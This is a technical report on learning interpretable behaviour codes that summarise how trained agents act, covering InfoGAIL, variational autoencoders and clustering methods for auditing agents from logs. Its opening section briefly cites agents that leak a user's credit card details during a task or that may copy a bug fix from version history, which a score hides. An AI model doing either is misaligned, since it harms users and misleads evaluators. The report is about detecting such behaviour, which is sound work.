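# Interpretable codes that summarise how a learned agent behaves

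## What a behaviour code is and what it has to do

A behaviour code is a short label or vector of numbers that represents one recurring way a trained agent acts. An agent is any program that observes its surroundings, picks an action, observes the result and picks again, such as the controller of a simulated car or robot arm, or a language model that browses the web. A learning algorithm finds the codes without labelled examples, mostly by compressing records of what the agent did. Robotics researchers want these codes so that they can switch a machine from one way of doing a task to another. The codes are also useful for auditing, because a person may have time to review a dozen codes, each with a few examples and a count of how often it occurs, instead of ten thousand records.

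An agent's policy is the rule it uses to pick its next action. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) restates the standard definition, in which a policy maps each state of the world either to one action or to a probability for every possible action, written $\pi(a \mid s)$. When the policy is a large neural network, nobody can read the rule off its weights, so a reviewer who wants to know how the agent behaves has to look at what it does.

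### Equal scores, different behaviour

The reviewer usually gets a score. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) ran language-model agents 21,730 times on nine benchmarks and collected 2.5 billion tokens (word fragments) of logs, which would take roughly sixty working years to read at an ordinary speed. Accuracy figures are quick to read, but they combine outcomes that a reviewer would want to distinguish. Kapoor and colleagues point out that web benchmarks give the same zero to an agent that declines to answer and to one that leaks the user's credit card details during the task. A passing score can also be ambiguous. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) give the example of a coding agent that fixes a bug, which may have worked out the fault or copied the patch from the project's version history.

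*Rollout Cards* (2026) breaks scoring into steps: choosing a batch of runs, keeping some fields of each record, and applying a rule that turns those fields into a number. Each step can drop information that readers can't recover from the number alone, so the loss is permanent if nobody keeps the records.

Small control problems show the same thing more clearly, because the experimenter knows which behaviours exist. Longhini, Emukpere and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Mode Discovery for Fine-tuning Multimodal Generative Policies*, started with a policy that could reach any of four goals on a plane and trained it further by several methods. Two of the resulting policies had a success rate of 1.00, but one still reached all four goals while the other reached only one. Omidshafiei, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond Rewards*, likewise found different behaviour with nearly equal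 returns in a three-agent game.

Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026), in *Position*, put the problem formally. Let $M$ be the score and let $\phi$ be a property that the reviewer cares about, such as whether the agent cheats. If two policies exist with

$$M(\pi_A) = M(\pi_B) \quad \text{but} \quad \phi(\pi_A) \neq \phi(\pi_B),$$

then $M$ does not identify $\phi$. The remedy that they propose is a further function $B$, computed from the agents' runs, that comes out different whenever $\phi$ does.

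Cherep and colleagues call reading a few runs good practice but insufficient, because small samples are unreliable and people tend to find in them what they expected. A behaviour that occurs in 1% of runs is absent from a random sample of twenty about 82% of the time. Adding more metrics helps only with properties that somebody has already thought of and defined.

A set of behaviour codes, with the frequency of each, is a candidate for $B$ that does not need such a list in advance. However, the codes are not guaranteed to capture the differences in $\phi$, because an algorithm that learns without labels picks up differences that are large or regular in the data.

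### Modes, codes, encoders and decoders

Suppose a simulated car comes up behind a slower truck, and an engineer records 1,000 runs. The car passes without a collision every time, so its score is perfect. In 700 runs it overtakes on the left and in 300 on the right, on a road where the law forbids overtaking on the right. These numbers are invented, but in *InfoGAIL*, Li, Song and Ermon (2017) trained a simulated car to pass on either side, depending on the value of a two-value code.

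A trajectory, $\tau = (s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, \dots, s_T)$, records the states the car encountered and the actions it took in one run. Behavioural modes are distinct, recurring ways of acting in comparable situations, such as overtaking on the left and overtaking on the right. Longhini and colleagues write the mode as a variable $z$ with a few possible values, each with its own distribution of trajectories, $p(\tau \mid z)$. A behaviour code is a learned stand-in for $z$. For the car, two values are enough, say 0 and 1. An encoder maps a trajectory to 0 or 1, and a decoder maps 0 or 1, together with the situation on the road, to driving behaviour.

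Training does not tie the value 0 to the word "left", so the reviewer has to look at the driving that goes with each value and choose a word for that value.

Longhini and colleagues call a policy like the car's multimodal, because in statistics a mode is a peak of a probability distribution, and a policy that puts high probability on two ways of overtaking has two peaks. *Guided Discovery of New Behaviors using Diffusion Policies* (2026) uses the word in the same way when it counts the ability to represent several behaviours as a major advantage of diffusion policies, which are networks that start from random noise and refine it step by step into a sequence of actions. Elsewhere in machine learning, "multimodal" means that a model takes several kinds of input, such as images and text. A robot policy can have either property without the other, so from here on this report uses "multimodal"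 only for inputs and calls a policy with several behaviours many-moded.

### Small, regenerable, readable

A reviewer can use codes in place of the record of an agent's behaviour only if there are few enough to go through, each code can regenerate the behaviour it stands for, and a person can say what each code means.

The first two demands have a precedent in Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization*. Their summaries were not codes but sets $T$ of $k$ state-action pairs from the agent's behaviour. The best summary of a given size is the one from which a reader, whom they model as an algorithm $M$ (no relation to the score above), reconstructs a policy $\hat\pi$ as similar as possible to the true policy $\pi^*$:

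$$\max_{T} \; \rho\big(\hat\pi(T, M),\, \pi^*\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad |T| = k,$$

where $\rho$ measures similarity. They tried two such readers, one that infers the agent's goals and plans from them, and one that copies the action from the most similar state it has seen. Summaries chosen for one reader mostly served the other badly. They also put the summaries before 147 people, who had to predict the agent's actions in states that the summary left out. So a claim that a summary regenerates behaviour is incomplete until one knows who or what does the regenerating.

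In one of their simulations, a drug-treatment problem, a reconstructed policy earned nearly the same value as the original although it predicted the original's actions poorly. The summary can therefore have the same problem the reviewer faced. This is a good reason to measure success by comparing regenerated behaviour with recorded behaviour, without using the score.

A set of codes can meet two of the demands and fail the remaining one. For example, each of the car's 1,000 runs could have its own code, with a caption such as "pulls out to the left 30 metres behind the truck". Every code would regenerate its run and anyone could understand it, but the reviewer would still have to read 1,000 items.

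An algorithm could use only two codes and divide the runs between them in a way no driver would. Under code 0, the car might overtake on the left for some combinations of speed, distance and road curvature and on the right for others, with code 1 covering the reverse. The decoder receives the state of the road as well as the code, so it could still reconstruct every manoeuvre correctly, even though nobody could say what code 0 means.

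A person could instead sort the runs into "confident" and "hesitant". These labels are in plain English and may be fair, but no mechanism turns "hesitant" back into driving. If the "hesitant" pile mixed left and right passes, nothing in the procedure would reveal it. With a decoder, the reviewer can count the mismatches where the decoder goes left and the record goes right.

### What does the regenerating

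Three different things can turn a code back into behaviour, and for an audit the choice between them matters a great deal.

An imitator is a second policy that learns to behave like the recorded one. Li and colleagues train a policy $\pi(a \mid s, c)$ that receives the code $c$ as an extra input. They train a classifier to distinguish the imitator's state-action pairs from the recorded ones, and train the imitator to make that harder. The imitator acts in the simulator during training, so it produces whole runs. Surrogate models, which Saulières surveys, are similar. They are readable policies, often decision trees, that learn to imitate an opaque one.

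A decoder that predicts actions has a more modest task, because it never has to act in the environment. Omidshafiei and colleagues give it a recorded state and a code, and train it to assign high probability to the action the agent took. The method needs no access to the agents' internals, the environment or even the rewards, so it suits an outside auditor who has only logs.

The remaining possibility is to make the audited policy itself do the work, by steering it. Longhini and colleagues use a policy $\pi_\theta(a \mid s, w)$ whose action depends on the state and on random noise $w$. In their discovery stage they freeze this policy and train a small steering policy $\pi_\psi(w \mid s, z)$, which chooses the noise according to a code $z$. The combined behaviour is

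$$\pi(a \mid s, z) = \int \pi_\theta(a \mid s, w)\, \pi_\psi(w \mid s, z)\, dw.$$

In words: the code picks the noise, and the frozen network turns the noise into an action as it always did.

Suppose that code 1 produces overtaking on the right. If an imitator was driving, this shows that a second network, trained on the car's record, overtakes on the right. The original car probably does so too, at least on roads like those in the record. On other roads the two may behave differently, and a mismatch could come from either the code or the imitator. An action-predicting decoder has the same weakness. Only steering tests the agent directly, because the car under audit itself overtakes on the right, in a situation that the reviewer can choose.

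Steering requires more than the record of the agent's behaviour. The reviewer needs the policy itself and a way to control its noise or its internal activations. The policy also has to respond to that control, which Longhini and colleagues assume from the start. Steering shows what the agent can do, but not how often it does it. The steering policy is rewarded for making the codes easy to tell apart, and the noise that achieves this may be rare when the agent runs on its own, so the reviewer has to go back to the record to measure frequencies.

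### Entropy and mutual information

Entropy measures how evenly behaviour divides among modes. If a fraction $p_i$ of the runs falls into mode $i$, then

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i.$$

Entropy measures the average uncertainty about which mode the next run will show, in bits if the logarithms are to base 2. A car that always overtakes on the left has entropy 0, a car that splits evenly between left and right has 1 bit, and the 700–300 car has 0.88. In the four-goal experiment, where entropy was scaled so that an even split comes to 1, the collapsed policy had 0.00 and the policy that kept all its modes had 0.99.

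Entropy over modes presupposes that somebody has already sorted the runs. Mutual information measures whether a code has anything to do with the behaviour in the first place:

$$I(z; \tau) = H(z) - H(z \mid \tau).$$

Here $H(z)$ is the uncertainty about the code before watching the run and $H(z \mid \tau)$ is the uncertainty that remains afterwards, so the difference is how much the driving reveals about the code. It is zero when the car drives identically under codes 0 and 1. This can easily happen because, as Li and colleagues explain, a policy that merely receives a code as an extra input can ignore it. They therefore also reward mutual information during training.

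Computing it exactly would require the true probability of each code given a run, which is not available. The usual way round is to train a second network $Q$ that infers the code from the run, and to use the bound

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\log Q(z \mid \tau)\big] + H(z) \;\le\; I(z; \tau).$$

The left-hand side rises as $Q$ improves, but never exceeds the true value. Longhini and colleagues tested a version of this bound with four equally likely codes, for which $H(z)$ is $\ln 4$, about 1.39 nats (a nat, the unit for natural logarithms, is 1.44 bits). On a policy trained to reach a single goal, the inference network did no better than chance and the estimate was 0.00 nats. The estimate was 0.58 with two goals and 1.06 with four. Perfectly separable modes would have given 0.69 and 1.39, so the estimate rose with the number of modes but was below these values, as a lower bound can be.

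It also matters whether the code is informative about the agent's actions or about the states it visits. A robot arm with spare joints can move them in many ways while its hand follows one path, so a code might completely determine the joint commands without affecting what happens in the world. Longhini and colleagues therefore measure the code's information about states rather than actions.

Mutual information measures only how well behaviours can be told apart. A code that reliably shifted the car by twenty centimetres within its lane would score as well as one that chose between left and right. The score also doesn't depend on whether the code is readable.

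### Autoencoders and sparse autoencoders

The standard device for learning codes from a record is the autoencoder, an encoder $f$ and a decoder $g$ that learn together to reproduce their own input:

$$\min_{f,\,g} \; \mathbb{E}\,\big\lVert x - g(f(x)) \big\rVert^2.$$

Here $x$ might be a trajectory written as a long list of numbers. The code $f(x)$ is much shorter than $x$, so the error stays low only if the code stores the information that most helps reconstruct the input. For the car, an obvious candidate is which side of the truck it passed on.

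Omidshafiei and colleagues use a variational autoencoder, in which the encoder returns a probability distribution over codes. Their full objective has one layer of codes for the group and another for each agent. Reduced to one agent and one code, it is to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t, z)\Big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z \mid \tau) \,\Vert\, p(z)\big).$$

The sum rewards correct prediction of the recorded actions. The other term measures how far the encoder's distribution $q$ departs from a default distribution $p$ that is the same for every run, so it penalises each bit of detail about the particular run. The weight $\beta$ sets the strength of this penalty. A large $\beta$ gives coarse codes, and if $\beta$ is large enough, the code carries no information about the run.

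A sparse autoencoder usually works on different material: the activations of a network, that is, the numbers that pass between its layers while it computes. It rewrites an activation vector $x$ as a much longer list of features $h$, of which only a few are active at once:

$$h = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e x + b_e), \qquad \hat{x} = W_d h + b_d, \qquad \text{loss} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert h \rVert_1.$$

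ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, and the $\lambda$ term adds a penalty for every active feature. This is meant to make each feature correspond to one thing a person can name, instead of having many things share the same few numbers.

Such features are small in a different sense from the car's code. Few are active at any moment, but the whole list may run to many thousands, too many for a reviewer to go through as they could two codes. The decoder $W_d$ regenerates an activation vector, not a manoeuvre, so to find out whether a feature stands for overtaking on the right, somebody has to change it inside the running policy and watch where the car goes.

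## Codes learned by an imitator

The two-value driving code comes from InfoGAIL, which Li and colleagues designed to learn from recordings of people. The demonstrations mix several ways of doing a task and aren't labelled by which way they show. From them, InfoGAIL learns a policy $\pi(a \mid s, c)$ that acts differently for each value of the code $c$. Hausman and colleagues published a closely related method in the same year. According to *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (2026), their policy also has a hidden "intention" variable, and training maximises the mutual information between that variable and the behaviour.

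### Adversarial imitation

The simplest way to imitate a driver is behavioural cloning, which trains a network to predict the recorded action from the recorded state. Its weakness is that errors build up. A small mistake puts the car slightly outside the recorded situations, which makes the next prediction a little worse, so the car drifts further.

InfoGAIL builds on generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), the contest between imitator and classifier from the previous section. GAIL reduces the build-up of errors because the imitator practises in a simulator. The classifier, called the discriminator $D$, estimates the probability that a single state-action pair came from the imitator and not from the recorded expert. The objective rests on the discriminator's score,

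$$V(\pi, D) = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\pi_E}\big[\log\big(1 - D(s,a)\big)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\pi}\big[\log D(s,a)\big],$$

where $\pi_E$ is the expert's policy, available only through the recordings. The discriminator learns to raise $V$, and the imitator learns to lower $V - \lambda H(\pi)$, in which $H(\pi)$ rewards it for keeping some randomness. The simulator is a black box with no gradients, so the imitator has to learn by reinforcement learning, with a low value of $D$ as its reward.

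Li and colleagues assume that each recorded run comes from one of several expert policies, but that the record doesn't show which. They give the imitator the code $c$ to represent the choice of policy. However, the GAIL objective does not reward the imitator for using the code, because the discriminator never receives it and is trained on state-action pairs pooled from all the runs. An imitator that passed on the left in 70% of runs and on the right in 30%, regardless of the code, would match the record as well as one whose code decided the side.

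### Deriving the information term

The remedy is the mutual-information reward from the previous section. The mutual information between code and run can also be written as

$$I(c;\tau) = H(c) + \mathbb{E}_{c,\tau}\big[\log P(c \mid \tau)\big],$$

where $P(c \mid \tau)$ is the true probability of each code given the run. The inference network $Q(c \mid \tau)$ approximates it. For any $Q$,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\log P(c \mid \tau)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\log Q(c \mid \tau)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P(\cdot \mid \tau)\,\Vert\,Q(\cdot \mid \tau)\big)\Big].$$

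The last term measures how far $Q$ is from $P$, and it is never negative. Dropping it leads to the lower bound already given, which Li and colleagues call $L_I$:

$$L_I(\pi, Q) = \mathbb{E}\big[\log Q(c \mid \tau)\big] + H(c) \;\le\; I(c;\tau).$$

The bound is exact when $Q$ equals the true distribution, as Fu, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Ess-InfoGAIL*, point out.

Both terms of $L_I$ are easy to obtain. To estimate the expected logarithm, the experimenter draws a code, runs the imitator with it, and checks how much probability $Q$ gives to that code. The other term, $H(c)$, is a constant, equal to 1 bit for two equally likely codes. The experimenter therefore raises the bound by training $Q$ as an ordinary classifier and rewarding the imitator for behaviour that $Q$ classifies correctly. The drawn codes serve as the labels, so no hand-labelling is needed. If $Q$ can only give each of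 two codes a probability of one half, the expected logarithm is −1 bit and the bound is zero. The full objective is the GAIL objective minus $\lambda_1 L_I(\pi, Q)$, minimised over $\pi$ and $Q$.

Whole runs of camera images take a lot of computation to process, so in practice $Q$ receives one state-action pair at a time. A pair cannot carry more information about the code than the run it belongs to, so this still gives a lower bound, but a looser one. It also favours differences that show in individual frames. Such a $Q$ might not distinguish two drivers who differ only in the order of their manoeuvres.

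### The training loop

Each round of training has four steps:

1. Draw a batch of codes from $p(c)$ and let the imitator drive one run for each, with the code fixed from start to finish.
2. Take equal numbers of state-action pairs from these runs and from the demonstrations, and update $D$ to separate them better.
3. Update $Q$ to predict the code better from the imitator's pairs.
4. Update the policy, with a reward for pairs that $D$ mistakes for recorded ones and that $Q$ assigns to the right code.

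The demonstrations enter this loop only through the discriminator, so $Q$ never trains on them. After training, $Q$ still works as the encoder because it returns a code for any recorded pair. The code-conditioned policy is the decoder.

### Circles, turns and overtaking

Li and colleagues first tried InfoGAIL on a point that moves through a plane at constant speed, where the policy controls only the direction. Three scripted experts each traced a different circle. Behavioural cloning drifted off the paths. GAIL drew circles but did not separate the three experts, even though its policy took a three-valued code as input. InfoGAIL traced a different expert's circle for each value of the code.

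People driving in a racing simulator provided the demonstrations for the driving experiments. The imitator received camera images, its own speed and recent actions, and the damage to the car. In one set of demonstrations the drivers took a bend in either the inside or the outside lane, and in the other they overtook on either the left or the right. Each set had 80 runs of 100 frames, and the code had two equally likely values. Early in training the imitator often crashed and did not separate the two ways of driving. By the end, its runs under the two values were clearly distinct, with a few exceptions.

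GAIL without the information term passed the other car on the right and then swung suddenly to the left. Li and colleagues attribute this to the discriminator, which scores each state-action pair separately, so an imitator can match most pairs by joining pieces of two different manoeuvres into one run.

To test whether the codes matched the human modes, they applied $Q$ to the recorded overtaking. It assigned 81.9% of the state-action pairs correctly.

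| Method | Needs labels | Accuracy | Bits per pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | no | 50% | 0 |
| k-means | no | 55.4% | 0.01 |
| PCA | no | 61.7% | 0.04 |
| InfoGAIL | no | 81.9% | 0.32 |
| SVM | yes | 85.8% | 0.41 |
| CNN | yes | 90.8% | 0.56 |

K-means groups nearby data points, and PCA (principal component analysis) finds the directions in which data vary most. The support vector machine (SVM) and convolutional neural network (CNN) are classifiers that learn from labelled examples. Without labels, InfoGAIL came within four percentage points of the SVM, which is the best evidence that its codes describe both the people's driving and the imitator's.

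The bits in the last column do not come from Li and colleagues. They are a conversion of the accuracies, which assumes that the two modes are equally common and that errors are as likely in one direction as in the other. Under these assumptions a classifier with accuracy $p$ conveys

$$1 + p \log_2 p + (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits, which for $p = 0.819$ is about 0.32. So one frame of driving, passed through $Q$, resolves about a third of the uncertainty about which way the driver was overtaking. Even the CNN reaches only 0.56, perhaps because many frames look alike whichever side the driver has chosen. A whole run should reveal more than a frame, but 100 frames are not 100 independent pieces of evidence, because neighbouring frames are nearly identical.

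### Choices made before training

The method finds the codes without labels, but the experimenter fixes a good deal in advance.

One such choice is the distribution $p(c)$, which Li and colleagues make uniform. Suppose the record is the one with 700 left passes and 300 right passes. If each of two equally likely codes stands for one side, the imitator passes on the right half the time, which is too often. To reproduce the recorded mixture when code 0 always means left, code 1 has to produce 40% left and 60% right. Fu and colleagues show the problem with four circular paths, two common and two rare, which InfoGAIL fails to separate. They address it by learning $p(c)$ along with the policy and labelling between 0.5% and 2% of the data. A single learned distribution may still be too simple, because the mixture of behaviours can depend on the situation. *Understanding Multimodality in Generative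 Behavioral Cloning* (2026) describes policies without a discriminator in which the probability of each code depends on the current state, written $p_\psi(z \mid s)$.

The experimenter also has to specify the number of codes, as the survey *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025) notes. Mone, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert (2026), in *A Behavior-first approach to Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, measured how a wrong number affects Ess-InfoGAIL. They scored the codes by normalised mutual information, which is 1 when the codes match the true modes exactly. For a hopping robot with three modes, the score was 1.00 with three codes, 0.58 with six and 0.42 with twelve. For a robot arm with six modes, it was 0.90 with six codes, 0.74 with three and 0.62 with twelve. Several behaviours have to share a code when there are too few, and the method splits behaviours that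 belong together when there are too many, because it has to use every code.

Finally, InfoGAIL holds one code for the whole run, which suits a single overtaking manoeuvre but not a journey in which the driver turns, brakes and changes lanes. Sharma, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *Directed-Info GAIL*, let the code change at every step. The usual information term does not carry over, because it would have $Q$ infer the current code from the entire run, including the part that has not happened yet. They replace it with directed information, which uses only the past:

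$$I(\tau \to c) = H(c) - \sum_t H\big(c_t \mid c_{1:t-1}, \tau_{1:t}\big).$$

The imitator performed at least as well when it split behaviour into sub-tasks, earning an average return of 5,084 on a simulated walking robot, against 4,858 for plain GAIL. *Hierarchical Imitation Learning of Team Behavior from Heterogeneous Demonstrations* (Seo and Unhelkar, 2025) extended changing codes to teams whose members see only their own surroundings. Each member has one learned rule for acting within a sub-task and another for switching to the next. This approach describes a team better than one fixed code does, although the experimenter still supplies the list of possible sub-tasks.

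### Matching the code to the driver

InfoGAIL draws its code at random at the start of a run. Kuefler and Kochenderfer (2018), in *Burn-In Demonstrations for Multi-Modal Imitation Learning*, wanted an imitator that could take over from a particular driver partway through a journey. With a random code, a car that had been following closely at high speed might suddenly start driving cautiously.

Their method, Burn-InfoGAIL, infers the code from a "burn-in" demonstration, a recording of the driver up to the handover. In their experiments, this recording lasted five seconds, or 50 time steps. $Q$ predicts a code for each state-action pair in the recording, and the imitator then continues driving with the code predicted most often.

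However, $Q$ now both supplies the code at the beginning and predicts it at the end, so it can achieve perfect accuracy by always giving the same answer. In training without a safeguard, accuracy did become perfect while the codes carried no information about driving style. Kuefler and Kochenderfer prevent this by rewarding entropy in the codes across all the demonstrations, which pushes $Q$ to use every code equally often. This reward brings back the assumption that all styles are equally common.

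Burn-InfoGAIL was tested on scripted drivers of four kinds: aggressive, passive, fast but keeping their distance, and slow but following closely. Their true styles were known, so the codes could be checked against them. On adjusted mutual information, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for a perfect match, Burn-InfoGAIL scored 0.38, compared with 0.16 for InfoGAIL and 0.24 for a variational autoencoder followed by k-means. An SVM trained with labels scored 0.95, so the recordings contained enough information to recognise nearly every driver's style, and the codes learned without labels missed much of it.

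### When the demonstrator is an agent

Those scripted drivers were programs, so the experiment resembles a small audit. Agents have some practical advantages over people as subjects, since an agent can produce thousands of runs and a reviewer with access to it can check what it would do in any state. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) uses this access to train a decision tree on states that either the agent or the tree itself reaches, so the agent can supply the right action wherever the tree makes a mistake. Some agents also compute a value for every available action, which human demonstrations could not provide. *So, Tell Me About Your Policy* (2025) trains its surrogate on these values as well as on the chosen actions.

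The variation may also have a different source in a learned agent. A person's driving depends on habits and skills that the recording leaves out, and the code stands in for them. An agent may have no such traits. If it always takes the same action in the same recorded state, an accurate imitator needs no code, because the state determines the action. The information term would then work against imitation, since the code could become recognisable only if the imitator departed from the agent's behaviour. Codes of this type make more sense for an agent that chooses at random among several actions, for one whose log omits part of what it observed, or for a record that pools several agents.

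Access to the agent also lets researchers measure how closely the imitator follows it. *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025) and *ReShap* (2026) define fidelity as the share of states in which the readable policy outputs the same action as the original. For continuous actions such as steering angles, *ORCAID* (2026) uses the mean squared difference between the two policies' actions. Fidelity can be modest even in favourable conditions. In *xSRL* (2024), a graph summarising an agent's behaviour predicted at most 63.4% of its actions.

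Exact agreement is a poor measure of imitation when an agent can do the same task in several ways. Suppose the car chooses its side at random, going left with probability 0.7. An imitator that chooses independently with the same probabilities agrees with it $0.7^2 + 0.3^2 = 58\%$ of the time, while one that always goes left agrees 70% of the time, so the imitator that never goes right gets the higher score. A fairer test would infer the code from each recorded run, set the imitator to that code and compare its actions with the recorded ones.

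### The imitator is not the audited agent

The main objection to using these codes in an audit is that they describe the imitator rather than the agent it imitates. Mone and colleagues make a similar complaint about the whole family of methods, in which an analyst can study a code only by running the policy it controls. If that policy fails to learn some behaviour, the codes get worse too, and it is hard to tell whether the policy or the codes are at fault.

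The driving experiments give reasons to worry that an imitator will behave differently from the driver it learned from. To reduce collisions, Li and colleagues added a constant reward for every time step that the imitator stayed on the road. This makes sense for training a good driver, but a reviewer wants to see the collisions. In a further experiment, without codes, they rewarded speed, and the imitator drove farther on average than the person it had learned from (1,227 against 1,204 units of distance). An imitator can also drive worse than its model. In Kuefler and Kochenderfer's tests, Burn-InfoGAIL was off the road for 7.4% of time steps and in collision for 6.1%, while the scripted drivers almost never left the road or collided. A reviewer who watched only the imitators would find faults that the drivers did not have, and might miss some of the drivers' own faults.

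High fidelity weakens the objection but does not remove it. On ordinary prediction tasks, Eshbaugh (*Faithful to What?*, 2025) found simple surrogates that closely matched a neural network but failed to reproduce what made it more accurate than simpler models. Newer imitators can also distort the mixture of behaviours they imitate. In *IMLE Policy* (2025), a diffusion policy favoured one of two ways of pushing an object, and a related type of model averaged the two.

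The best defence is to exclude the imitator's own driving from the final evidence. $Q$ assigns codes to recorded pairs, so a reviewer can use it to sort the original runs and then watch those runs directly. The 81.9% figure measures this use of the codes. The imitator then serves only to train $Q$ and, through its driving, to suggest what each code means.

Another response is to build the codes into the agent. Hayat, Singh and Namboodiri (2019), in *InfoRL*, keep the information term but replace the demonstrations with the reward for the task. They trained a four-legged robot that received the same reward for walking in any direction, and a continuous code came to control its heading. They also trained a robot arm with two, three or four equally good goals. When the code had as many values as there were goals, each value led to a different goal. *UpSkill* (2026) applies the same principle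 to language models that solve reasoning problems. These codes belong to the trained agent itself, but the information term influences what the agent learns, so researchers cannot use the method to audit an agent already trained without it. Longhini and colleagues avoid this problem by applying the bound to a frozen policy.

### Sorting before imitating

CoMI-IRL, a method by Mone and colleagues, finds the codes before it trains an imitator, whereas InfoGAIL does both at once. It first trains an encoder that places similar runs close together. It then links each run to its nearest neighbours and looks for stable groups, so nobody has to choose the number of codes. Finally, it trains an imitator on each group.

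The method was tested on runs from policies trained by reinforcement learning in five simulated robot tasks. Its groups matched the true modes better than Ess-InfoGAIL's codes in four tasks and equally well in the fifth, although Ess-InfoGAIL was given some labels and the correct number of codes. On a walking robot, the normalised mutual information was 0.78 for the method's groups and 0.45 for Ess-InfoGAIL's codes. Two of the tasks are weak evidence, because plain k-means also sorted their runs perfectly when it had the right number of groups.

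In a task where a two-jointed arm reaches for one of six targets, CoMI-IRL sorted the recorded runs into twelve groups. Mone and colleagues examined the groups and found two for each target, one with the elbow bent up and one with it bent down. The experimenters had not counted these as separate behaviours. Ess-InfoGAIL's imitator mostly settled on one elbow position per target, and no code could select the other. The imitators that CoMI-IRL trained on the separate groups reproduced both positions.

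## Codes inferred from recorded trajectories

InfoGAIL has to train its imitator in a simulator, which an outside reviewer may not have. Other methods learn behaviour codes from logs alone. They differ mainly in whether one code covers a whole run or a single moment of it.

### A code for the group and one for each agent

Omidshafiei and colleagues called their variational autoencoder MOHBA (Multiagent Offline Hierarchical Behavior Analyzer). Its full version is meant for several agents acting at once. For each run, it infers a joint code $u$ that represents what the group did and a local code $z^i$ for each agent $i$. Each code is a vector of four or eight numbers, so the modes appear as clusters of nearby vectors rather than as ready-made labels.

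The method assumes that a run comes about in three steps:

1. Draw a joint code $u$ from a default distribution $p(u)$.
2. For each agent, draw a local code $z^i$ from a distribution $p(z^i \mid u)$ that depends on the joint code.
3. At every time step, let each agent choose its action from $\pi^i(a^i_t \mid s_t, z^i)$.

The last step does not use the joint code, so the joint code can influence an agent's actions only by making some local codes more likely than others. Omidshafiei and colleagues defend this choice by citing a common practice in multi-agent training, where agents may learn together but each acts on its own information.

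Under these assumptions the probability of a run is

$$p(\tau) = \int p(u) \prod_i p(z^i \mid u)\; p(s_0) \prod_t \Big[\, p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t) \prod_i \pi^i(a^i_t \mid s_t, z^i) \Big]\, dz\, du.$$

MOHBA is trained to make the recorded runs as probable as possible. The integral over all possible codes is intractable, so the method maximises a lower bound on the logarithm of this probability. The logarithm turns the product into a sum, and the terms $\log p(s_0)$ and $\log p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$ drop out because they don't depend on the trained parameters. Since the objective then doesn't include how the environment responds to actions, MOHBA needs no simulator.

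What remains is

$$J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t,i} \log \pi^i(a^i_t \mid s_t, z^i)\Big] - \beta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_i D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z^i \mid \tau)\,\Vert\,p(z^i \mid u)\big)\Big] - \beta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(u \mid \tau)\,\Vert\,p(u)\big)\Big],$$

where $q(z^i \mid \tau)$ and $q(u \mid \tau)$ are the encoders, which read the whole run before they output a code.

The sum over actions is the reconstruction term, which rewards the decoder for predicting each agent's recorded actions from its local code. Every prediction starts from a recorded state, so mistakes cannot build up as they do in behavioural cloning. For the same reason, a good score does not show that the decoder could complete a full run.

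The middle term links the two levels by comparing each agent's local code with what the joint code predicts. An agent's penalty is zero if the joint code fully predicts what the agent does, and grows if the joint code predicts nothing, because the local code then has to carry the information alone.

The last term is the usual variational autoencoder penalty on detail in the joint code. The default distribution $p(u)$ is a mixture of eight Gaussians, which allows separate clusters. The penalty's weight $\beta$ rises from zero in repeated cycles during training, because a penalty that is strong from the start can leave the codes with no information. Even a milder penalty can leave rare modes without separate codes. When Omidshafiei and colleagues raised $\beta$ from 0.0001 to 0.01, the clusters overlapped a little more, while reconstruction hardly changed. The length of the code vectors affected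 reconstruction more, and in a harder task longer vectors also tended to produce more joint clusters.

### Three hills and two circles

The simplest test was a game in which three agents start at the centre of a plane and earn reward by climbing any of three hills. Omidshafiei and colleagues trained the agents 50 separate times and saved 25,000 runs of 50 time steps from throughout training, including the aimless early ones. One cluster of joint codes contained the early runs. In another, all three agents went to the top-left hill. In a third, two agents went to the bottom-left hill and the other went right. Each agent's local codes formed three main clusters.

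In this game, different behaviour earned nearly equal returns. For two such training runs, the local codes showed that two of the agents behaved differently from one run to the other, while the remaining agent behaved the same way in both.

In a second game, two agents earn a reward if both enter region A or if one enters A and the other enters B, but not if both enter B. Each agent learned to visit either region, so its local codes formed two clusters. MOHBA found one joint cluster for each of the three combinations that the agents had settled on, out of four possible.

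An example shows why the objective favours this. Suppose the three combinations are equally common and treat the codes as plain labels. Describing each agent separately takes 0.92 bits per agent, or 1.84 bits in total. Describing the pair with one of three joint labels takes $\log_2 3 = 1.58$ bits, and the joint label determines both local codes, so they need no more bits. The difference, about a quarter of a bit, is the mutual information between the two agents' choices.

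The same codes can be used to track a group through training. In one training run, the pair kept switching between two joint clusters. The local codes showed that one agent had settled on a region while the other kept changing regions, which accounted for every switch in the joint behaviour.

Omidshafiei and colleagues trained two simpler models for comparison. The first is an LSTM, a network that reads a run step by step and predicts the next action. Its final internal state is the code for the run. The second is a flat autoencoder, which has no local codes and gives the joint code directly to every agent's decoder. The table lists the error in predicting actions and the average distance of runs from the centre of their cluster. Lower is better for both.

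| Model | Action loss, hills | Spread, hills | Action loss, coordination | Spread, coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 4.8 | 0.47 | 2.9 | 0.34 |
| Flat autoencoder | 6.9 | 0.18 | 5.0 | 0.16 |
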